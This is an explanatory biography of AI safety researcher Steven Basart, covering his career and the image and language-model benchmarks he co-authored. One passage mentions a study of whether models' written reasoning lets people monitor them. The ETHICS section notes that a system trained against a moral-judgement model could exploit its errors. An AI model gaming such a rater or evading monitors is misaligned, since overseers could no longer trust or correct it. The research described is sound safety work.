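# Steven Basart: education, research career and role at the Center for AI Safety

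## Education, jobs and posts at the Center for AI Safety

Steven Basart is a machine learning researcher and engineer who joined the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, in 2022. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Chicago in December 2021, while working as a software engineer at SpaceX. Most of his papers introduce datasets and tests for AI models. The early ones deal with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and the later ones with language models and AI agents that carry out tasks. He wrote nearly all of his papers with co-authors, and most of them with Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS.

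Fortune (2026) describes the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) as an AI safety nonprofit. In *AI Safety Research*, a running list of its papers with a statement of principles, CAIS says it aims to reduce "high-consequence, societal-scale risks posed by AI". Its technical research builds tests and methods for existing systems, and its conceptual research draws on safety engineering, international relations and philosophy. CAIS chooses not to pursue work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general.

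Hendrycks took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song advised him, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Dan Hendrycks*. The Forum also credits him with the GELU activation function, a small mathematical component of many neural networks, and with several widely used tests of AI models. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, wrote a 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems with Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of what safety researchers should work on.

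### Benchmarks and author lists

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which Basart co-wrote, used a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then told it that its answer was wrong. They recorded how often the original answers were right and how often the model changed its answer. The same questions therefore measure both knowledge and sycophancy, and a knowledgeable model may still change its answers often.

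Basart's contribution to a benchmark is harder to measure, because the evidence is mostly author lists. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, has 19 preprints from July 2019 to December 2025, not counting conference versions of the same work. His dissertation is the only one he wrote alone. Hendrycks is a co-author on 14 of the 19, Song on nine and Steinhardt on eight.

Basart is 44th of 54 authors on a 2024 benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and the senior researcher last, so his place in the list doesn't show whether he wrote questions, ran models or maintained the servers.

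Basart's name appears on 13 papers in CAIS's list, and on four of them it has an asterisk, which usually marks authors who contributed equally. On two of the four, he shares the asterisk with the first author, who is Hendrycks on a November 2019 paper and Richard Ren on a July 2024 paper about safety benchmarks. On the other two, he shares it with Kevin Zhao (July 2019) and Norman Mu (June 2020), while Hendrycks is listed first without an asterisk. This probably means that the two marked authors on each paper contributed equally, behind Hendrycks.

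The symbols also vary in meaning from paper to paper. Fitz and colleagues use the asterisk for the corresponding author. *DIODE* (Vasiljevic, Kolkin and colleagues, 2019), which Basart co-wrote, uses it for someone who did most of the work before moving to another institution, and uses a dagger for people at the University of Chicago. Only a paper's own footnotes can establish what its symbols mean.

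### Training and first jobs

Basart took an associate degree in biochemistry and then a bachelor's degree in computer science and biochemistry at the University of Miami, according to his profile on The Org, an online directory of company staff. The profile gives no dates for either degree or for the start of his doctoral studies in Chicago.

Basart submitted his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, to the university's Division of the Physical Sciences in December 2021. It is about how to keep a model working when conditions change, and much of it draws on papers he had already published with Hendrycks and others.

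He also interned at HERE, a digital mapping company, and at Google Brain, then Google's main deep learning group. Neither internship is dated. The Org links his work at HERE to algorithms for automated driving, while MATS's *Steven Basart*, a profile from a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, mentions only predictive models. The two descriptions are compatible, since software for automated driving has to predict what is ahead. At Google Brain he spent a summer on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. MATS adds that he worked on fact-checking and content abuse. His dissertation is almost entirely about images, but this internship gave him some practice with text. Without a date, it is unclear whether that came before he began to publish on language models or at about the same time.

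Basart directed AI infrastructure at Autobon AI and managed the integration of its data systems into AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. MATS lists this job without dates, and The Org omits it. It may have come before SpaceX or overlapped with his studies.

SpaceX is the first of Basart's employers for which dates are available. According to The Org, he worked there from February 2021 to May 2022 on satellite programmes that included Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, and "the SDA contract". SDA probably stands for the Space Development Agency, a US military body that buys satellites. According to MATS, he was a Software Engineer II who improved the Kubernetes environments behind satellite operations and supported Starlink's mobility project. Kubernetes is software that distributes programs over many computers and restarts them when they fail. Starlink uses "mobility"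 to mean service for customers on the move, such as ships and aircraft.

At SpaceX, Basart did engineering for a working satellite network, which seems to have had little to do with image classifiers. Yet he kept publishing. He co-wrote a benchmark of competition mathematics that appeared as a preprint in March 2021, a month after he started the job, and one of programming problems that followed in May. Most of the work on the first must have been done before he took the job. His dissertation came ten months into it, so he finished his doctorate while working as an engineer. It is unknown how much of the dissertation he had written by February 2021.

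### How the collaboration with Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Song began

Neither Basart nor Hendrycks appears to have explained in print how they came to work together. Degrees, acknowledgments and author lists suggest that they began working together in Chicago.

Hendrycks has a degree from the University of Chicago. According to The Org's *Dan Hendrycks*, he also did research on machine learning safety under Kevin Gimpel at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a graduate institute for computer science. He and Gimpel published a paper in October 2016, which gives a rough date for that connection.

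Basart had ties to the same institute. He co-wrote a 2019 paper with Vasiljevic and others that presents a collection of photographs with laser depth measurements. His affiliation on the paper is the University of Chicago, but his e-mail address is at the institute. Most of his co-authors, including Gregory Shakhnarovich and Mohammadreza Mostajabi, belonged to the institute.

Those names help identify the people Basart thanks in his dissertation, mostly by first name. Among the professors who mentored him, he thanks a "Greg" for help with research ideas and with thinking about life after his studies. Among "friends and colleagues" he thanks a Dan, a Mohammadreza and a Mantas. All four names match people he had published with or would soon publish with: Greg Shakhnarovich, Dan Hendrycks, Mohammadreza Mostajabi and Mantas Mazeika. "Dan" very probably means Hendrycks because the name appears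 with "Mohammadreza" and "Mantas", and Hendrycks, Basart, Mazeika and Mostajabi had published a paper together in November 2019, with Steinhardt and Song as the other authors.

*Natural Adversarial Examples*, a study of photographs that mislead image classifiers, was Basart's first paper with Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Song. It appeared in July 2019, and Zhao was also an author. Hendrycks and Song had already published a paper together, without Basart, in June 2019. Most likely, Basart knew Hendrycks, or knew someone who did, and Steinhardt and Song joined the work as Hendrycks's advisers at Berkeley.

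Hendrycks and Basart may have met as students, but it is unclear whether they overlapped at Chicago, because the dates of Hendrycks's time there and the start of Basart's doctorate are missing. Mazeika, who had been publishing with Hendrycks since December 2018, could have introduced them, as could a colleague at the institute. The acknowledgments confirm friendship or collegiality by the end of 2021, but there were already seven joint papers by then, so they cannot show what came first.

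### Posts at the Center for AI Safety

According to the directory The Org, Basart left SpaceX and joined CAIS in May 2022. He had been writing with Hendrycks for almost three years by then. The Org lists Hendrycks as executive director only from January 2023, which would mean Basart joined eight months before Hendrycks took that title.

CAIS's list of papers goes back to 2016 and includes much that Hendrycks wrote as a student, along with Basart's papers from 2019 and 2020, before he joined. A paper's presence on the list is therefore no evidence that its authors worked for CAIS when they wrote it. The earliest listed paper with Basart as an author after he joined is from October 2022 and is about predicting how videos make people feel.

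Sources give three titles for his post. In a profile that was online in December 2025, MATS uses "Research Manager" in the heading and "Research and Reliability Engineer" in the text. As of February 2026, The Org lists him as "Manager of Research and Development" for the whole period since May 2022. These may be successive posts, or different names for one job that combines research, engineering and management. No dated promotion suggests successive posts, and MATS uses two of the titles in the same profile with no sign of conflict.

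The descriptions of Basart's work are more informative than his job titles. MATS says he works on data evaluation and on infrastructure for AI safety projects. In industry, a reliability engineer keeps large computer systems running, so the job continues what he did at SpaceX and Autobon AI. Such work may also explain his middle places on long author lists. Benchmarking dozens of models takes computing clusters, data pipelines and data checks, and someone who provides these could well earn authorship without having designed the study. This is a guess about his role, and it does not fit every paper, because the asterisk on the July 2024 paper gives him equal standing with its first author.

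The Org describes the purpose of Basart's post as making the next generation of AI safer through research and "field building", which means bringing more people into a line of research and supporting them there. Mentoring is one form of field building, and MATS lists Basart as a mentor. He may also have mentored at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, but the evidence for this is weaker and comes from a cached web page. The initiative runs a paid, full-time research fellowship in Harvard Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its second spring round offered up to 15 places for about ten weeks, with outside mentors and in-house research managers.

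Two papers from late 2025 seem to have come from such mentoring. In October, Austin Meek and three others published a study of whether the written reasoning of language models allows people to monitor them, with Basart as the last of five authors. In December, Gracjan Góral and Marysia Winkels published a method for making language models more honest, again with Basart last. Hendrycks is on neither paper. Supervisors are normally listed last, and a mentoring programme would produce small teams from outside CAIS's usual circle of authors. It is unclear from the author lists alone which programme, if any, brought these people together. Meek is also listed immediately after Basart on a CAIS paper from the following April.

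### Present role

*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues, April 2026) is the latest paper on CAIS's list with Basart's name. It measured whether language models behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad. The list marks four of the 21 authors with a dagger (Yury Orlovskiy, Rishub Tamirisa, Alice Gatti and Basart) but has no key to the symbol. The project's own citation for the paper has no marks beside any of the names.

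The dagger could mark a second group of equal contributors, below the three authors with asterisks, or another affiliation, as it did on the 2019 depth paper. It could also mark people who did the work at CAIS and had since left, a common use of such footnotes. CAIS's next papers slightly support the last reading. By late September 2026 its list had four further papers, and none of the four authors with daggers is on any of them, while nine of the 17 without daggers are. But the other eight without daggers are absent too, and with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

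CAIS's list of papers has eleven in a row without Basart between July 2024 and October 2025, although he was working there throughout, according to The Org's dates. Fitz and colleagues still gave his affiliation as CAIS in September 2025. His absence from four papers in the five months after April 2026, one of which Hendrycks wrote alone, is therefore no sign that he has left.

The latest dated source for Basart's post at CAIS is The Org's profile, which in February 2026 described him as the current Manager of Research and Development. It is uncertain whether he still works there in December 2026.

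## Doctoral research on image classifiers, 2019 to 2021

Basart's dissertation is about a weakness of image classifiers, which often failed on pictures unlike the ones they had trained on. Some researchers had called classifiers "superhuman" because they did so well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. But ImageNet photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and a classifier can score well on them by using shortcuts. For example, cows usually stand in green pasture, so a classifier may label a picture "cow" based on the pasture alone.

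Basart defines robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions". Usually what changes is the data, and a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. In some shifts the classes stay the same and only the pictures change, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise a cartoon of a lighthouse. In others, the picture shows something that belongs to none of the classes. An ImageNet classifier has no "none of these" option, so it needs a separate score to flag unfamiliar inputs for a person or a backup system, a task called out-of-distribution detection.

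### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Basart is the third of five authors on *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The team collected two sets of unedited photographs that classifiers get wrong. ImageNet-A shows things that belong to ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-O shows things that don't.

For ImageNet-A, the team picked 200 of the 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake. They downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. They discarded a photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes selected clear pictures of a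 single object by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network test, 1,452 made the shortlist and 80 went into the set. The full set has 7,500 images.

A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and the team estimated that its graduate students got about 90% on ImageNet-A itself. The team had used ResNet-50s to choose the pictures, so a low score for ResNet-50 was expected, but networks with other designs also failed on them, with DenseNet-121 scoring 2.16% and VGG16 2.63%. Many errors seemed to come from backgrounds, colours and textures. The networks associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, and labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

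Most of the remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues tried did little. Several used data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. The best of these, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy to 7.3%. Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, lowered accuracy to 1.68%. Even fine-tuning on four fifths of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve accuracy on the remaining fifth. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 14 million images, brought accuracy to 11.41%.

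Changing the network's design helped more. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet-50, scored 14.59%, and the 152-layer Res2Net scored 22.4%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored highest, at 28.2%. Unlike the other networks, it does not use convolutions (local filters). But DeiT's training included Mixup, an augmentation method that had added about four percentage points to a ResNet's score, so the

 design may not explain the whole gain.

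For ImageNet-O, the team removed the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K, kept pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, and selected 2,000 by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which looks like ImageNet's triceratops but belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. A good detector should rank such pictures as stranger than ordinary ones. The team measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high when the top of the ranking contains many strange inputs and few ordinary ones. Random ranking would score about 16.67%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%. Better networks improved detection much less than they improved accuracy on ImageNet-A.

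### Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit

The ImageNet-O results used the maximum softmax probability, the standard detection score at the time. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed an even simpler score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Basart is second of six authors.

A classifier first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. For n classes with logits z₁, …, zₙ, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

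pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The two detection scores are then as follows, with higher values for stranger inputs:

Maximum softmax score = −max pₖ

Maximum logit score = −max zₖ

Suppose a classifier has three classes: Norwich terrier, Norfolk terrier and candle. A photograph of a terrier produces the logits (8, 7.9, 1), and a photograph of a gong produces (2, 0, 0). By the softmax score, the terrier is more unusual because its top probability is about 0.52, compared with 0.79 for the gong. The terrier's top probability is low only because two similar breeds split the total. By the logit score, the gong is more unusual because its top logit is 2, compared with 8 for the terrier.

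Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to every logit would leave them unchanged. Basart explains in the dissertation that softmax keeps the order of the classes within one picture but can change the order of the pictures. The problem grows with the number of similar classes, because more of them share the probability.

This argument doesn't prove that the logit score is better. The usual training loss also depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. Researchers have to test whether that level separates familiar inputs from strange ones.

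Hendrycks and colleagues used three measures. The first was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The second was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a strange input gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so chance is 50%. The third was the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold was set to catch 95% of strange inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the scores were nearly equal, with an AUROC of 90.08% for softmax and 90.22% for the logit. The logit score led by a wider margin with networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scenes, when the strange inputs were random noise, textures and unfamiliar scenes.

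The dissertation and the paper give somewhat different figures for the softmax score. In the dissertation's table, softmax has a higher AUPR on ImageNet than the logit score, 48.26% against 45.68%, although according to the text, the logit score does better on all three measures. The paper gives 37.0% for softmax, which is probably correct because the results for each kind of strange input in its appendix average about 37%.

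When Hendrycks and colleagues tried the logit score on ImageNet-O, it did slightly worse than softmax across more than ten networks, even though they had selected the dataset's pictures to defeat the softmax score. Pictures that closely resemble a known class can probably produce a high logit as well as a high probability.

### Strange objects in driving scenes

The same paper introduced the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, because a self-driving car has to identify which part of the view is unfamiliar. A detector must score every pixel of a street scene. Earlier tests had pasted foreign objects into photographs, where a detector could spot them by their mismatched lighting or edges.

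CAOS has two parts. For StreetHazards, the team placed 250 kinds of unusual 3D objects, including kangaroos, pirate ships and bathtubs, in the driving simulator CARLA and re-rendered each scene so that the lighting matched. Networks trained on 5,125 images without these objects and were tested on 1,500 images with them, from towns not in the training data. BDD-Anomaly uses real street photographs, but its anomalies are everyday objects. The team removed every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training data and used 810 images with these objects as the test.

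The logit score beat softmax on both parts of CAOS, as it had on whole images. Each cell in the table gives the softmax result, then the logit result, in per cent.

| Test | False alarms (lower is better) | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.3 / 35.8 | 85.2 / 87.2 | 37.0 / 45.8 |
| Places365 | 53.0 / 36.6 | 76.0 / 85.8 | 8.0 / 19.2 |
| StreetHazards | 33.7 / 26.5 | 87.7 / 89.3 | 6.6 / 10.6 |
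| BDD-Anomaly | 24.5 / 14.0 | 87.7 / 92.6 | 3.7 / 5.4 |

The low AUPR on CAOS is partly due to the rarity of anomalous pixels, which make up only 0.83% of the average BDD-Anomaly image. Both scores also produced false positives along the outlines of ordinary objects, where two classes meet. The logit score produced fewer of these, perhaps because the logit of one class rises as that of its neighbour falls. A detector that wrongly flags 14% of ordinary pixels while catching 95% of anomalous ones is far from ready for use in a car.

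### ImageNet-R and DeepAugment

Researchers at the time disagreed about whether methods that help with artificial distortions, such as added noise, also help with real-world changes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) tested this with several new datasets. Basart is the second of its 13 authors. Footnotes in all three of these papers with Hendrycks credit Basart with equal contribution.

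ImageNet-R, the largest of the new test sets for ImageNet classifiers, has 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to collect only photographs. The team took most of the ImageNet-R images from Flickr. Paid workers checked the images first, and then graduate students checked them. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the images, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes.

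The team also introduced DeepAugment, a form of data augmentation that distorts pictures with a neural network whose input and output are both pictures, such as one built for compression or for increasing resolution. While a training picture passes through the network, DeepAugment randomly alters the network's weights and intermediate values, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with more varied distortions than rotation or cropping could produce. The team trained the classifier on the clean pictures and two distorted copies of the training set, one made with a compression network and the other with a resolution network. Untrained networks with random weights also produced useful distortions.

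DeepAugment cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 57.8%. Adding AugMix, which combines simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its colours, cut it further to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary pictures hardly changed, at 8.0%. A larger network, ResNet-152, had an error of 58.7% on ImageNet-R without either method. Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K barely helped, at 62.8%.

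DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 19 percentage points on ImageNet-C, an older test with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs to see whether such gains carry over to real pictures. Every type of method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. Together with the ImageNet-R results, this is good evidence that training on artificial distortions can help with natural ones.

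But the gains didn't extend to every kind of change. The team also trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% on new pictures from those countries to 56.7% on shopfronts in France. DeepAugment made the error on French shopfronts slightly worse, at 59.1%, probably because it makes a classifier less dependent on texture, which helps with paintings but not with unfamiliar building styles. The shopfront experiment is hard to repeat because the team couldn't release the images. Basart argues in the dissertation that robustness has several dimensions and that no single test can measure it.

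### Images with several labels and few-shot learning

The methods did worse still on images with several labels. DeepFashion Remixed, another dataset from the 2020 paper, contains clothing photographs that may show more than one garment. The team trained networks on medium-sized, partly hidden garments, then tested them on photographs with a different garment size, visibility, viewpoint or zoom. A ResNet-50's mean average precision (higher is better) was 77.6% on photographs like those it was trained on and averaged 55.1% across eight changed sets. DeepAugment, AugMix, pretraining and larger networks raised both figures by at most a few points, and the gap between them stayed at 22 to 24 points in every case.

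Basart concludes that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to carry over to images with several labels. But the experiment can't show that the labels were the cause, because DeepFashion Remixed also differs from ImageNet-R in its subject and in the changes it tests, and the shopfront pictures had only one label each.

Detecting unfamiliar objects in such images went better. The softmax score doesn't suit them because it makes the label probabilities add up to one, even though several labels can be correct at once. The maximum logit doesn't have this constraint, and it reached AUROCs of 90.9% and 90.3% with networks trained on two collections of everyday scenes, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. Isolation forest, an older outlier detection method, did worse than chance on both.

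The dissertation adds a "typicality score", which compares the network's output for a picture with its average output when it predicts that a given object is present. The score makes use of the tendency of some objects to appear together. It gave fewer false alarms than the maximum logit (28.1% against 35.6% on PASCAL VOC, and 39.7% against 40.4% on MS-COCO) but had slightly lower AUROCs, so neither score was clearly better overall.

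The last experiments in the dissertation are on few-shot learning, in which a model has to handle a new class after one or a few examples. Basart treated this as a set membership problem. A network received one or five pictures of a class and had to decide whether another picture belonged to the same class. It was trained on 64 classes from miniImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and tested on 20 new ones.

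All seven network designs scored 50% on the new classes, the same as random guessing. Two networks pretrained on Places365 did slightly better, scoring 51% and 53% after one example and 53% and 57% after five. Basart reports that the models learned set membership for the training classes, and concludes that the task as posed is unsuited to few-shot learning. Because the seven designs were so different, their identical scores could also be due to a flaw in their shared setup, such as stacking the pictures together as a single input.

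### The DIODE depth dataset

Basart also did image research without Hendrycks. He is ninth of eleven authors on the 2019 paper about DIODE, a dataset for estimating how far away things are in a photograph. Vasiljevic and colleagues scanned homes, offices, streets and forests in three cities with a surveyor's laser scanner that measures up to 350 metres. The training set has 8,574 indoor and 16,884 outdoor images. DIODE was the first public dataset to cover both settings with the same equipment.

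DIODE also shows the effect of distribution shift. A network trained only on indoor scenes had an average error of 1.5 metres indoors and 12.1 metres outdoors. One trained only on outdoor scenes had an average outdoor error of 5.0 metres. Training on both gave average errors of 1.1 metres indoors and 5.5 metres outdoors.

### How researchers use the tests

Researchers use ImageNet-A for testing, not training, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes. ImageNet-R is also only a test set. Hendrycks and colleagues advise training only on the usual 1,000 classes before testing on ImageNet-O, because the test is trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K.

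Other researchers have also taken up the methods. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) applied a similar selection procedure to object detection, which requires a model to locate objects as well as name them. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic continued the work on detection from logits in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), rescaling a trained network's logits to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Automatic Scene Generation* (2024), a survey of programs that create scenes, still listed DIODE among the standard depth datasets.

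It is unclear how the models of late 2026 score on these image tests. The results above come from models of 2021 or earlier and are a poor guide. Even in the 2020 paper, pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures cut a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has many drawings and other artworks, so Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was new to that network. The same doubt applies to any model trained on pictures from across the web. Such a model may even have trained on some of the test images, since many images in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R came from public websites.

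## Tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and ethics for language models, 2020 and 2021

In 2020 the group that had tested image classifiers began to test language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The two lines of work overlapped, as the team gathered moral scenarios for its first language benchmark that spring, before the paper on ImageNet-R came out in June.

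Within a year, the best language models beat human performance on GLUE, a collection of language tasks released in 2018, and they did so about as quickly on its harder successor. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) argued that such tests missed most of the specialised knowledge that models learn from books and websites.

### Moral judgements: ETHICS

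Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts.

| Part | What the model reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | A reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something | Whether it is reasonable |
| Duties | An excuse for not walking a dog, such as that the dog has just had a walk | Whether it is reasonable |
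| Virtues | A man holds a lift door for someone who is running | Whether a trait such as "polite" fits him |
| Well-being | Two similar events | Which is more pleasant |
| Commonsense morality | A first-person account of an action | Whether the action was clearly wrong |

Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples. Other workers then relabelled the examples, and the team dropped any that caused much disagreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

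For well-being and commonsense morality, the score is the share of correct answers. In the other three parts, the examples come in related groups, and a model gets credit only if it answers every example in a group correctly. Random guessing on a group of four yes-or-no questions succeeds with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

After training on ETHICS examples, the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the normal test and 47.9% on a harder one, compared with 24.2% for guessing. The team gave GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, only a few examples in its prompt, and it scored 39.3% and 32.3%. As with ImageNet-A, the team built the harder test from examples that models got wrong. It selected them using small versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which partly explains the low scores of larger, related models.

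A model can predict moral judgements without acting on them, just as a swindler may know what other people would condemn. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed only to measure a model's knowledge of morality, and called the work "just a first step toward creating ethical AI". They suggested using the predictions to filter a chatbot's answers or to steer another AI system away from bad actions. The predicting model would not need good motives for this, but it would have to be accurate, because a system trained to get good ratings from it could exploit its mistakes. The models of 2020 made strange mistakes. For example, RoBERTa-large rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000.

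How widely people share the dataset's values is also debatable. The team avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment, and nearly all the workers came from Western countries. When English-speaking workers in India relabelled the short commonsense examples, they agreed with 93.9% of the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many disagreements came from idioms and misunderstandings, but they acknowledged that the dataset should cover more communities.

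Larger models generally did better on ETHICS, so a rising score may reflect general ability more than progress in safety. Many safety benchmarks have this problem, which Basart examined in a 2024 paper.

### Academic knowledge: MMLU

The Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, or MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and the correct answer is 76. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. Hendrycks and colleagues did not include a large training set because they wanted to measure what models had already learned from reading.

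An invented question in the same style shows how the scoring works:

Which planet takes about 88 days to orbit the Sun?
(A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Neptune

The prompt for GPT-3 ended with "Answer:", and the researchers took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer. If the probabilities were 0.30 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.10 for D, the model's answer would be B, which is correct and earns one point. It would also earn one point if the probability of B were 0.99, but none if A were slightly more probable than B. The final score is the percentage of correct answers.

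The highest score in 2020 was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a model already trained on other question sets. The largest GPT-3 got 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Online workers without special training got 34.5%. The team estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. GPT-3's scores by subject ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy.

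### Wrong answers in MMLU

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, after fourteen experts rechecked 100 questions from each subject. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sample. The answer key was wrong for about 30% of the virology questions, so a model that gave the correct answer would lose the point.

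Other questions had several correct options, or none. One econometrics question refers to an equation that isn't there. Some college chemistry questions had run over several lines in the original source, and part of the question had ended up as option A while the real option D was missing.

Gema and colleagues found that removing the faulty questions changed the ranking of models in the five subjects they compared. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model moved from 16th to joint first. But faulty questions can't explain all the changes. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, a drop that removing faulty questions could cause on its own only if they made up at least 84% of the set. The scores for the full set came from HELM, a separate evaluation project, so differences in how the two teams ran the models probably account for some of the changes.

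The audit produced a corrected resource, MMLU-Redux, which marks the faulty questions so that researchers can leave them out. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) covered 100 of the same high school mathematics questions, and its findings matched the audit's on 99. On the remaining question, an auditor had changed a right answer to a wrong one. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) then reported invalid questions in this subject that an earlier revision had missed.

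Such errors can outlast the original benchmark. Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the wrong answers along with the questions.

### Competition mathematics: MATH

MMLU has only a few hundred mathematics questions, all multiple choice with four options. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from US high school competitions, for which a model has to produce the answer itself. In one problem, Tom has six marbles, three of them yellow and identical and the other three red, green and blue, and the model has to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, because there is one pair of yellow marbles and there are six pairs with two different colours.

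Each problem comes with a worked solution that ends in a boxed answer. A program compares the model's final answer with the boxed one, ignoring spaces and treating forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The program doesn't check the reasoning, and on one problem GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, reached the correct answer of 8 through nonsensical algebra.

GPT-2 also had the best score, 6.9%, after extra training on about five million computer-generated exercises and 100,000 problems from the teaching website Khan Academy. GPT-3, without this training, got 5.2%. For comparison, six university students each tried 20 problems in an hour without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. These scores were only a rough guide to human ability, and four of the six students had co-written the paper.

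Making models larger helped so little that, on the trend at the time, a model would have needed about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, compared with GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that progress would need new algorithms. Having GPT-2 write out its solution before answering lowered its accuracy to 5.3%. They thought one early mistake could make the rest of the solution wrong.

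### Programming: APPS

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, took 10,000 problems from Codeforces, Kattis and other websites where programmers practise. The easiest involve tasks such as counting the vowels in a string, and the hardest come from programming competitions. The model writes a program in Python, and the researchers run it on test cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs. They used two scores:

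Test case average = the mean, over all problems, of (test cases passed / test cases for that problem)

Strict accuracy = problems with every test case passed / all problems

A program that passes nine of ten test cases counts as 0.9 towards the first score and zero towards the second. Both scores were better measures than BLEU, a common measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer. BLEU scores rose on the harder problems even though the programs worked less often.

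The best model was GPT-Neo, with a test case average of 10.15% and a strict accuracy of 1.12%. It solved none of the competition problems. GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 test problems.

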